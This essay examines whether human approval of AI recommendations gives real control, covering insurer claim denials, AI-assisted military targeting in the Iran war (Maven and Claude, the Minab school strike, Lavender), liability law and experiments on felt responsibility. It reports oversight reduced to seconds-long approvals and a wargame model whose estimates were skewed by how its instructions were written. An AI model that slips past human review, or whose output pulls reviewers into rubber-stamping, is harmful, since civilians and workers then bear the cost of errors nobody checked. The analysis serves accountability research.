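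Abulibdeh and colleagues are writing about clinicians who use AI to treat patients, not insurers' doctors who refuse claims, and their article presents an argument, not a new study. The argument goes too far as a general statement about medicine, given the experiment in which AI raised clinicians' accuracy on knee scans. It is more persuasive about places where clinicians have no time to disagree. They add that rules requiring constant human supervision are unrealistic in many poorer countries and may even increase risk. They want to move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools, which would make those who set the caseload more liable for missed errors.

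### When a fast approval is good enough

Muney defended PXDX by saying that it cheaply identified claims Cigna already had a right to refuse, and that reviewing each one by hand would require many more doctors and make medicine more expensive. The scale of the industry partly supports his argument. Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article produced by the software vendor CureIS Healthcare, says that American health insurers process more than 5 billion payment claims a year. Spending twelve minutes on each would take a billion hours, or the full-time work of more than half a million people. Knight proposes that people set the rules and decide the exceptions, while software handles clear cases.

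The earlier inequality can show when fast approval is reasonable, if *B* is the loss that catching an error prevents for anyone and *k* is the full cost of the review. Suppose an ordinary review costs $300 and catches half of wrong refusals. For a $350 blood test, a review prevents only $175 of loss on average even if every refusal is wrong, so it can never pay for itself. For $10,000 of nursing care, a review pays for itself once more than 6% of refusals are wrong. The same fast approval could therefore be sensible for the blood test and indefensible for the nursing care. This calculation counts only money, and a patient who goes without care may lose much more.

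Someone must also know the error rate, which appeals don't reveal, and the software must be able to tell routine cases from exceptions. Van Terheyden's claim looked routine because the reason for his test was in a file that the matching process did not open.

When reviewing a claim would cost more than it could save, the insurer could pay without review instead of refusing the claim, as Cigna had done with the nerve test. Paying for every unnecessary test raises costs for other customers, so an insurer might reasonably prefer a fixed exclusion. It could publish the exclusion so that patients know before they have the test, instead of sending a letter that implies a doctor considered their case. Where the law requires a clinician's own judgement, the law would have to change before the insurer could do this.

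The personnel bureau's problem is easier to solve if most of its files are minor. Suppose only 30 of a manager's 300 files carry a recommendation to dismiss. Checking those properly takes 360 minutes, which leaves 90 minutes for the other 270, or 20 seconds each. That is a sensible way to divide her day if the worst result of a mistake in the other files is a warning that the worker can easily have removed. But if three warnings automatically lead to dismissal, she is again approving some dismissals after 20 seconds of review.

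## Military targeting, where the AI proposes and a commander decides

A manager can reasonably approve minor warnings in seconds if the worker can easily have a mistaken one removed, but nobody can undo an air strike. Armed forces nevertheless use AI to prepare strikes in large numbers, and the Pentagon answers its critics by saying that people still make the decisions. How much control those people have depends on what information the commander receives and how much time she has to question it.

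### Target lists and draft plans

The software produces two main kinds of proposal. One is a list of nominated targets, meaning people, vehicles or buildings that it suggests attacking, often ranked by priority. The other is a draft course of action, a plan for which units should do what, in what order and with what support. A staff usually prepares several courses of action so the commander can compare them.

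A target list lets a commander compare one target with another, but she has to think of the alternatives to a strike herself, such as watching the building for another day or sending soldiers to arrest someone. The manager in the lateness case at least has a card for no action. Courses of action are closer to real alternatives, but three plans that all begin with an air attack can leave out a blockade, just as the personnel software left out the later shift.

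### From sensor data to approval

The American military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built by the data analytics company Palantir. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) explains that Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, then classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike packages. Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, ranks the targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that people previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*.

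In simplified form, a target passes through six steps, and most of them can remove something the commander might have wanted to consider.

| Step | What happens | What can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sensors record an area | Whatever no sensor covered |
| Classification | Software labels what it detects | Missed objects, and other possible labels for the same building |
| Nomination and ranking | Software proposes targets in order | Low-ranked targets, and any response other than a strike |
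| Weapon pairing | Software suggests a weapon and a strike package | Other weapons or times of day that might harm fewer civilians |
| Staff review | Analysts, lawyers and advisers check the proposal | Doubts that never reach the final summary |
| Approval | The commander approves, refuses or asks for more | Nothing further, but she may not know what has already gone |

Talbert described the triage trap in this setting, in which the commander sees only the target that passed the filter. Software can also influence the legal review. If Claude has already drafted a legal justification for the strike, the lawyer starts from that draft and must find a reason to disagree.

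Military Times reports that Maven correctly identifies objects roughly 60% of the time, according to Defense Department data. The system therefore relies heavily on later steps to discard mistakes. Those steps should catch many of them, so the figure doesn't imply that 40% of approved targets are wrong.

### The duties of those who plan and decide attacks

The law of armed conflict places three main duties on the people who plan and decide attacks:

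- **Distinction:** they may attack fighters and military objectives, but not civilians or civilian buildings.
- **Proportionality:** they must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
- **Precaution:** they must do what is feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm.

These duties don't depend on the technology. Lyngaas notes that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including any AI output.

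How much verification is "feasible" depends partly on the time available. A commander with seconds to stop an incoming attack can verify less than one planning to bomb a warehouse next week. But if a commander has chosen to approve hundreds of strikes in a day, it would be odd for the law to treat the resulting shortage of time as an excuse for verifying less.

### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is the main American policy on human judgement in the use of weapons. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a Department of Defense summary, people who use these weapons must also follow the law of war, and the weapons must have performed well under realistic conditions.

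Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for repeating the 2012 wording without clarifying it. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes similar wording from Britain ("appropriate human oversight") and NATO ("appropriate levels of judgment and care"). All three phrases let the armed forces decide what is appropriate, so a two-second approval doesn't clearly violate any of them.

The directive is also about weapons, and it defines a weapon system as autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" without further operator input once switched on. Software that recommends a target and waits for approval falls largely outside that definition. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank that wants the United States to adopt autonomous systems faster, argues that the definition should also cover the software directing the weapons. However, its proposed wording still refers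 to selecting and engaging targets without human intervention, so a program that needed a commander's click to approve each proposal would arguably remain outside it, even if the commander never refused one.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by early September) and review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the update. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Pentagon's plans as of 2 December for a new drone warfare headquarters, due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, but doesn't mention a new version of the directive.

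According to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted an amendment in June that, if enacted, would write the existing 2023 directive into law and effectively override the president's order. It would probably also keep the directive's focus on weapons. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, called the amendment a step forward but warned that without ways to hold people accountable, it might preserve only "the appearance of human control".

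International talks on lethal autonomous weapons have a similar limit. They concern weapons that can kill without a person making the final decision, so an accord might not affect commanders who approve targets from a list. *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, in the newsletter Banner and Backbone, reports that in November the members of a UN weapons convention agreed to "elaborate" an accord over the next two years. They avoided the word "negotiate" because some countries had rejected it.

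Pentagon staff have also followed the department's voluntary guidelines inconsistently. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, too few to establish how common these problems are.

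### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel launched their first strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They put the total at 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

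Military Times relies on *The Washington Post*, as Kane and Chaudhry do, but its account of the first day differs slightly. It reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates, while American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. If so, people may have selected many of the targets without the software.

Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) quotes a video in which Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his forces used AI tools to "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds". The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "humans make decisions" and that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Both statements could be accurate, but Hegseth's would be true whether a commander studied each target for an hour or approved it at a glance.

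How long reviewers took is unknown. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, divides 24 hours by a thousand strikes and gets about 86 seconds per decision. This figure shows how fast the campaign moved, but it would be the time available for each decision only if one person decided on the strikes one after another. If ten teams had shared them, each would have had over 14 minutes per strike, and planners may have studied some of the targets long before the war. Across all 38 days, the average was about 340 strikes a day.

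### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports that at least 168 people died, including over 100 children under 12. Other accounts put the death toll at 175.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026, the school had a website and was active on social media. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from intelligence that the Defense Intelligence Agency had not updated to show the school.

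More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. Lyngaas reported in May that it was still not clear whether AI had played any role in the error, and that the Pentagon was investigating. The public accounts leave several things open:

- whether Maven or Claude nominated or ranked the school, or people took the coordinates from an older target list;
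- whether anyone compared the coordinates with recent images or public information about the site;
- what the commander who approved the strike saw, and how long the review took.

Former military officials told Semafor that "humans — not AI — are to blame", pointing to old data that people had maintained and fed into Maven. The technology scholar Kevin Baker also thinks Claude was much less responsible than Maven and the officials behind it. In a passage that Small Wars Journal quotes, he blames the people who left a database out of date and those who built a system "fast enough to make that failure lethal". Both explanations assume that Maven supplied the old data for the strike, which the Pentagon has not confirmed. In *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, Iran's Mehr News Agency quotes a US senator who said there was no reason to believe that AI had been involved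 in targeting, but that she needed "to know that for a fact".

If outdated coordinates caused the strike, it could have happened without AI, because a commander who trusted a printed list with the same entry would have made the same mistake. Faster software can make such mistakes more likely to go unnoticed by leaving analysts less time to question how old an entry is. It could also prevent them by comparing each target with recent images and local websites much faster than an analyst could.

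### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026, the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing is better evidence of critics' concerns than of what happened in Central Command's headquarters.

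### Lavender

A 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine* described Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told Abraham that they had often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Israel's army denied using AI to identify militants. It said its systems only helped analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

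Outsiders can't easily check the officers' account because the officers spoke anonymously. But the army's description of its rules doesn't refute it, since a duty to examine each target doesn't show how long the examination lasted. The Amsterdam court had a similar difficulty with Uber's internal protocols. Just Security, a website on law and national security, cites reporting that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as though they were human decisions.

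If the officers' account is accurate, checking whether the target was a man might show that the system had mistakenly picked out a woman or child, but it couldn't show whether a particular man was a militant. To determine that, an analyst would need to know why the system had marked him, and probably to look for evidence it had not used. At Minab, by contrast, recent information about the building could have shown that it was a school.

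### What trials of AI-drafted plans can show

In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which software and human teams drafted courses of action for air operations. The results of such comparisons depend heavily on what counts as a viable plan. Suppose a human staff drafts three plans, all viable, while software drafts thirty in the same time, of which twenty are viable. The software has produced many more viable plans, but a commander who picked at random from its list would have a one-in-three chance of choosing an unviable one, and sorting them may use up the time the software saved. A plan can also be viable, with enough fuel and the right weapons, and still be unwise.

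Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes a wargame in which the US Army's Command and General Staff College used a language model to judge the likely results of two plans that people had written. The staff gave the model military manuals, the operation order and descriptions of both sides' capabilities. The model then estimated the outcome of each turn.

For the first plan, the staff described every friendly action in detail. The model's results consistently favoured their own side, and people often had to correct the results. For the second plan, the staff ran two copies of the model, giving one detailed instructions and the other only the main effort and key tasks. They found the second copy's results far more realistic. If this bias is general, an officer could make a preferred plan look better by describing it in more detail.

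In one turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down an enemy force of more than five. The model estimated that the battalion would keep 75% of its combat power while the enemy fell to 40%. The staff thought this too optimistic, but the model's explanation cited the full air and artillery support available to the battalion. They changed those assumptions and ran the turn again:

| Air support | Artillery | Friendly combat power remaining |
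|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The officers concluded that the model's reasoning was sound and that they had underestimated the supporting fire without realising it. Discovering that assumption was useful, but the reruns show only that the model responded sensibly to changes in its inputs. If all four estimates had been 20 points too high, the pattern would have been the same. The trial had no real battle or independent simulation to compare the estimates with, and the staff who wrote the instructions also judged which results were realistic.

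The officers described the human "gut check" as the final test of realism, but in their main example they abandoned their own gut judgment after reading the model's explanation. They may well have been right, but a convincing explanation of a wrong estimate could have persuaded them too.

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) discusses COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several courses of action. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, sees promise in the speed of such tools but warns against trusting their numerical measures. His main example is the Vietnam War, in which American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Units exaggerated the numbers to please their superiors, and the count was a poor measure of the enemy's determination to keep fighting. Relying on a planning system that compares the percentages of combat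 power left on each side could repeat that mistake. The warning is based on history rather than on a test of COA-GPT's plans.

### The case for speed

In May, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) quoted Hegseth telling senators that the United States "absolutely" had to stay ahead in AI and naming targeting as one of its uses. The military argument is that whoever understands a situation and acts on it first has the advantage. A mobile missile launcher may move before a slow staff finishes its paperwork, and soldiers may die as a result. CSIS argues that people cannot process the amount of data future drone warfare will involve, and that Russia is already learning from using autonomous systems in Ukraine.

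Michael Kurilla, a retired general who led Central Command, said that the difficulty of gathering and analysing data had limited the pace of operations in Afghanistan. His command later built a system that could handle over a thousand targets a day. Faster analysis could give reviewers more time for each target, but only if commanders don't use all the time saved to strike more targets.

Critics doubt that approval at that pace involves much judgement. Kane and Chaudhry support faster adoption, but they point out that Pentagon policy requires deploying new AI models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to learn how they fail. They also worry that operators will defer too readily to a fluent recommendation with precise coordinates.

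The War on the Rocks article accepts that Western armed forces can't keep their present oversight at machine speed, but argues that they should redesign it rather than abandon it. It draws on British doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser whether it would be wise. In its example, intelligence locates an enemy commander responsible for many deaths. Striking him would be lawful, but he is involved in secret talks that could lead to a ceasefire, and he is about to leave for an unknown destination. More data might improve the estimate of civilian casualties, but someone would still have to decide whether killing him was worth losing the talks.

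The argument for speed is strongest when the target is about to move, and much weaker when it is a building that has stood in the same place for years. A commander may want to hit a hundred such buildings in the first hour of a war to keep the advantage of surprise, but her staff can check them in the preceding weeks and again shortly before the attack. The school at Minab had been open for several years, so it could have been checked before the war began.

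## Who answers when the chosen option turns out wrong

Suppose the firm dismisses the worker who was late on five mornings, even though her manager had sent her to another site on two of them. The manager signed without opening the site log, and the firm had given managers 90 seconds per file. The vendor's software didn't read site logs, and a personnel officer had configured it to propose a sanction. The manager, the firm, the vendor and the personnel officer can each plausibly blame one of the others.

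In some countries, the worker may not need to say whose mistake it was. A British employee who qualifies can claim unfair dismissal against her employer, which must show a fair reason, and the tribunal then asks whether the employer acted reasonably. In most of the United States, an employer may dismiss someone by mistake unless a contract or statute forbids it, so she would need a different claim. Apart from unfair dismissal, there are four main routes to compensation:

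| Route | Usual defendant | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The manager, the employer or the vendor | The defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a loss that the law compensates |
| Vicarious liability | The employer | An employee committed a legal wrong in the course of the job, whether or not the employer was careless |
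| Disparate-impact discrimination (US) | The employer, and perhaps the vendor | A practice put a protected group at a significant disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The vendor or another company in the supply chain | The software was defective and caused a kind of damage that the directive covers, whether or not anyone was careless |

### The manager and her employer

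The manager may not have been negligent, even though she of all people should have known where the worker was. A court would ask what a reasonable manager would have done in her position, and perhaps nobody could have checked the site log in 90 seconds. The worker may also struggle to recover lost wages, because negligence in English law mainly compensates for injury and damaged property, and only exceptionally for purely financial losses. Negligence law therefore suits a patient wrongly sent home from hospital better than a worker wrongly dismissed.

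Vicarious liability lets a claimant recover from the employer, which can usually pay more than a manager. It requires a wrong by a person, so an error by software alone is not enough. If the software had sent the dismissal letter by itself, the worker would have to find somebody who had been careless in buying, configuring or supervising it. A careless human reviewer can therefore make the employer easier to sue.

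If the manager did as well as anyone could in 90 seconds, she may have committed no wrong for the employer to answer for. The worker would then do better to argue that the employer was itself negligent in setting the manager's caseload. The employer also answers for the personnel officer's carelessness. If the vendor's consultant chose the settings, the vendor answers for the consultant, and its contract with the employer may determine who finally pays.

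### Suing the vendor for discrimination

Suppose the software ranks sanctions by their similarity to past decisions, and the firm used to punish part-time staff, most of them women, more harshly. Among staff with lateness files, managers now dismiss 12% of the women and 6% of the men. An American worker could argue that the ranking has a disparate impact on women. She would have to show that the ranking caused the difference, and the employer could reply that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business.

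*Mobley v. Workday* will test whether the vendor can be liable too. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has disabilities, sued Workday in 2023, saying that employers using its software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* explains that, in her reasoning, an employer can't escape liability by delegating a traditional function such as hiring, and an agent who takes it on can be independently liable. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the *Employee Relations Law Journal*, adds that she distinguished Workday's tools from spreadsheets and email, to which employers delegate no responsibility.

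Dismissing workers, like hiring them, is a traditional function of employers, so the same reasoning could cover the lateness software. A court would have to decide whether software that shows dismissal as the top card of three performs that function or only helps the employer perform it.

In June 2026, Judge Lin also allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she rejected the argument that Workday's liability must depend on its customers'. If the plaintiffs prove their allegations, Workday is directly liable for its own part in the decisions.

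Workday's defence is largely that the people who use its software make the decisions. In a filing of 10 November 2026, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It asks the court not to let potentially millions of applicants sue as a class, and to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim. It argues that each customer configures the tools differently, that recruiters decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence the tools scored most of the 15,000.

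Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because if 100 people apply for one job, 99 will not get it, with or without the software. The court would need to know whether older applicants did worse where the feature was on. The plaintiffs also have trouble showing this because, according to Workday, their expert did not analyse age, which was missing from the data they obtained.

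They also cannot see some of Workday's own bias testing. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge ruled in May that attorney-client privilege protects this testing because Workday's lawyers had curated the data. Workday denies discriminating and told ITPro that it rigorously tests its products (*'The claims in the suit are false'*).

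Judge Lin will hear both November motions on 9 March 2027. The court has ruled on which claims may proceed but has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since October bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. The law would stop an employer from blaming the software, but Workday argues that the employers' staff made the decisions.

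### When the software is a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems and cloud services, as a product. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that a product is generally defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

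The directive would do little for the dismissed worker. It covers harm to people, damage to property and loss of non-professional data, but ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that it does not cover lost money, so she couldn't use it to recover her wages from the vendor. If the dismissal made her ill, she could try to claim for the illness, since the directive includes medically recognised psychological harm. But she would have to argue that a mistaken recommendation to dismiss someone is a safety failure, which is far from obvious. A patient harmed because software missed a tumour would have a much better case.

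The new rules also make it easier to prove a claim about complicated software. Once a claimant has made her claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, as Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains. If the vendor does not, the court can presume the product was defective. According to EUbusiness, a claimant who faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link may have to show only that it is likely. The vendor can still rebut these presumptions.

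A vendor might argue that the doctor who approved the output caused the harm. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) notes that a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a hacker exploits a vulnerability in its product. A doctor's careless review would probably not reduce it either, since the doctor is also a third party whose conduct adds to the effect of the defect.

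Software already on the market remains covered by the 1985 directive, so the old and new rules will both apply for about ten years. Countries are adopting the new rules at different speeds. Ireland had published no draft legislation by 4 December, although its government said it would meet the deadline. In Britain, the Law Commission has only proposed treating software as a product, and its consultation runs until 14 January 2027.

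Italy has gone further. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, a decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives people harmed by AI systems access to evidence and a rebuttable presumption of causation. The decree also makes it a crime to omit required human oversight measures from a high-risk system if the omission endangers life or safety.

### The moral crumple zone

Claimants usually prefer to sue an organisation that can pay, but public blame often falls on the person operating the system. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls that person a moral crumple zone when they are blamed for a failure they had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology.

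One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light led the operators to think the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the reactor contained too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. They made a serious mistake because they were misled by a display that somebody else had designed.

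The lateness software could mislead the manager in a similar way. If the software has only the clock-in times but the card reads "five unexcused late arrivals," the word "unexcused" is a guess presented as though someone had checked.

Chiodo and colleagues give a more recent example. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but repeatedly misclassified her, because its developers had not programmed it to recognise someone crossing the road away from a crossing. It first warned the safety driver 0.2 seconds before impact. Prosecutors charged only the driver, but Uber reached a settlement with the victim's family. Chiodo and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that both criminal and civil liability fell on the driver and that the law did not hold the company accountable at all.

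The driver was partly responsible. She had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at her phone, and an attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian without any warning. But Uber expected her to keep her hands hovering over the wheel of a car that had needed no input from her for 19 minutes. Few people can stay alert for long in those conditions, so blaming her alone ignored Uber's responsibility for designing the job that way.

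### Does more involvement make responsibility harder to assign?

Chiodo and colleagues argue that giving the person a bigger part in the decision involves an unavoidable trade-off. When a person makes a single choice at the end, her contribution is clear. If she and the software exchange questions and answers, the record shows more about how the result came about, but it becomes harder to tell whose contribution led to the failure.

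The simple arrangement is less clear than it seems, because a record of the manager's click doesn't show who is responsible for the missing later shift. The click makes it easy to name the manager, who may be a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

Now suppose the software asks the manager five yes-or-no questions and records her answers. She wrongly answers that none of the late arrivals had an excuse. An investigator corrects that answer and reruns the software, which then recommends no action. The longer exchange makes the process easier to explain and lets the investigator see exactly how the manager's mistake changed the recommendation.

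This test doesn't always work. Suppose the software recommends dismissal if the worker either had no excuse or had ignored an earlier warning, and the manager wrongly answered that both were true. Correcting either answer alone would still lead to dismissal, so neither mistake seems to have made a difference. A corrected answer might also have led to a question the manager was never asked, and the investigator can only guess her answer. Both problems become more likely as the exchange gets longer, so the trade-off does exist in some cases.

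It is avoidable, though, partly because responsibility depends on people's duties as well as on what caused the result. The firm could decide in advance that the manager answers for the facts she enters, the personnel officer for the filters, and the vendor for how the software combines them. Some disputes would remain, but far fewer than if the firm assigned duties only after a wrongful dismissal.

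Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts learn from British mesothelioma claims when nobody can separate the causes of a harm. Mesothelioma is a cancer caused by asbestos. Some victims had been exposed to asbestos by several employers and could not prove which exposure was to blame. In 2006, the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Within months, Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a victim can recover the full amount from any one liable employer.

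Parliament's version would be easier for the late worker, but harsh on a vendor that had played only a small part. Under the proportional version, a court would have to measure each party's contribution. Courts can estimate how long an employer exposed someone to asbestos, but there is no obvious way to measure how much a manager's five answers and a vendor's ranking each contributed.

### The drone experiment

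Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how responsible people feel when an AI limits their options. Their 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos of an autonomous delivery drone. Thirty seconds into each flight, a sound signaled a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject every option.

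The screen always listed six actions. One group could select any of them. For the other groups, a simulated AI greyed out the supposedly unsafe actions, leaving four, two or one. On the first nine flights, the AI always left the correct action available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one crash. They then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

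Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than those who had two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Participants with one action also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it.

The one-action group chose correctly more often in the first nine flights and decided faster. Cutting the list to four or two didn't significantly improve accuracy. In the wildfire game, by contrast, a short list helped players do better than either people or the AI alone. The difference may be that the drone system removed the least suitable actions first, which participants might not have chosen anyway.

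The paper is inconsistent about how responsible participants thought the AI was. Its abstract says this did not differ between groups, but the results report a significant difference between participants given one action and those given six. There was no significant difference in how responsible they thought the developer was.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove poor options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn that this could tempt designers to offer pseudo-choices. The final flight makes the warning more serious than they acknowledge. Nobody could have prevented that crash, yet participants with two or more actions felt more responsible for it than those with one. Their sense of responsibility seems to have depended on whether they appeared to have a choice. A manager given three bad options might likewise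 blame herself for a result she could not have avoided.

The experiment was limited because its participants were lay people and no real drone could crash. It also measured felt responsibility, which may differ greatly from legal liability, and did not ask about the employer, whom a court is often most likely to hold liable. Because the AI never removed the right action before the final flight, the results do not show how people would react to an AI that often did. For the same reason, the only group whose accuracy improved had nothing to add to the AI's choice, so Faas and colleagues question whether the law should require human oversight in such cases.

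### Does naming a reviewer protect the institution?

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) accuse companies and commentators of using "human in the loop" to make AI systems sound safe without explaining what the human does. They compare this to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. They also cite Ben Green's criticism that oversight policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm.

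Their strongest example is the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has withdrawn. It excluded systems in which a human played a role, so companies had a reason to say that a human was involved in theirs. The idea of AI liability rules has since returned, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that EU lawmakers were divided over it in October. If they revive the proposal with the same exclusion, companies will have that incentive again.

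The reply is that the victim can question a named person, but not a ranking. The worker's lawyer can ask the manager whether she opened the site log, how many files she had that day, and what happened the last time she rejected a recommendation. An employer that expects its managers to face such questions also has a reason to give them enough time to review each file.

The UnitedHealth lawsuit partly supports this reply, because the insurer's promise that clinicians would decide gave patients grounds to sue. But the patients have needed years of litigation to get this far, and most people who lose a job or a few weeks of nursing care will never question the reviewer.

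Neither side has good figures. Wilson and colleagues do not measure how common humanwashing is, but propose surveys and workplace observation to find out what reviewers actually do. There is also little evidence on whether organisations become more careful when they have to name someone.

Whether a reviewer adds to the employer's obligations or reduces them depends on the law. Under vicarious liability, the worker gains another way to sue the employer if the manager reviewing the decision was careless. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a reviewer's genuine involvement removes some of the employer's duties, so the employer has a reason to exaggerate her role. The charge of humanwashing is most convincing where a reviewer's name reduces what the institution owes. If the employer has to compensate the worker whether or not the manager was careful, it gains much less by blaming her and has a financial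 reason to give her more than 90 seconds.

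## Making the choice real and testing whether it is

An employer that wants its managers' reviews to count can change what a manager knows before she sees the options, what she can do with them, and what happens after she chooses. These changes all take time or money, and there is little evidence of how much several of them help.

### Before the options appear

The manager can record a provisional decision before she sees the cards, as in a human-first workflow. This is meant to prevent anchoring, in which a figure or proposal that people see early pulls their later judgement towards it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the example of a judge who sees a score rating a defendant as high-risk. The judge then tends to notice facts that fit the score and becomes more likely to agree with it.

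They report that making people think about a case first seems to partly counter anchoring, although people then like the system less. The protection is far from complete. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, everyone answered before seeing any advice, but most people who had been right about someone's income still gave up their answer when three AIs all contradicted it.

The recorded judgement can also be used to calculate the "switch fraction", which Ibrahim and colleagues describe as a measure of how often people abandon their own first answer for the AI's. If the manager initially disagrees with the software in 40 files and adopts its recommendation in 30 of them, her switch fraction is 75%. Unlike an override rate, this figure excludes the cases in which she and the software agreed from the start. The firm still has to find out who was right before it can call the switching a mistake.

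The extra step takes a few minutes per file, and a hurried manager may type "final warning" every time to reach the next screen. The firm could limit the step to files that might end in dismissal.

### In the option set

If the software lists the options it removed, the manager can see from an entry such as "later shift: no letter template" that the firm had a poor reason for dropping that option. She also needs a way to act on this, such as a write-in box or a button that sends the case back.

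Sterz and colleagues call a control that only seems to make a difference a "pseudo-option". A broken stop button is one, and so is a send-back button that always returns the same three cards. The firm can test the send-back button by sending back a file with a new fact and seeing whether the cards change.

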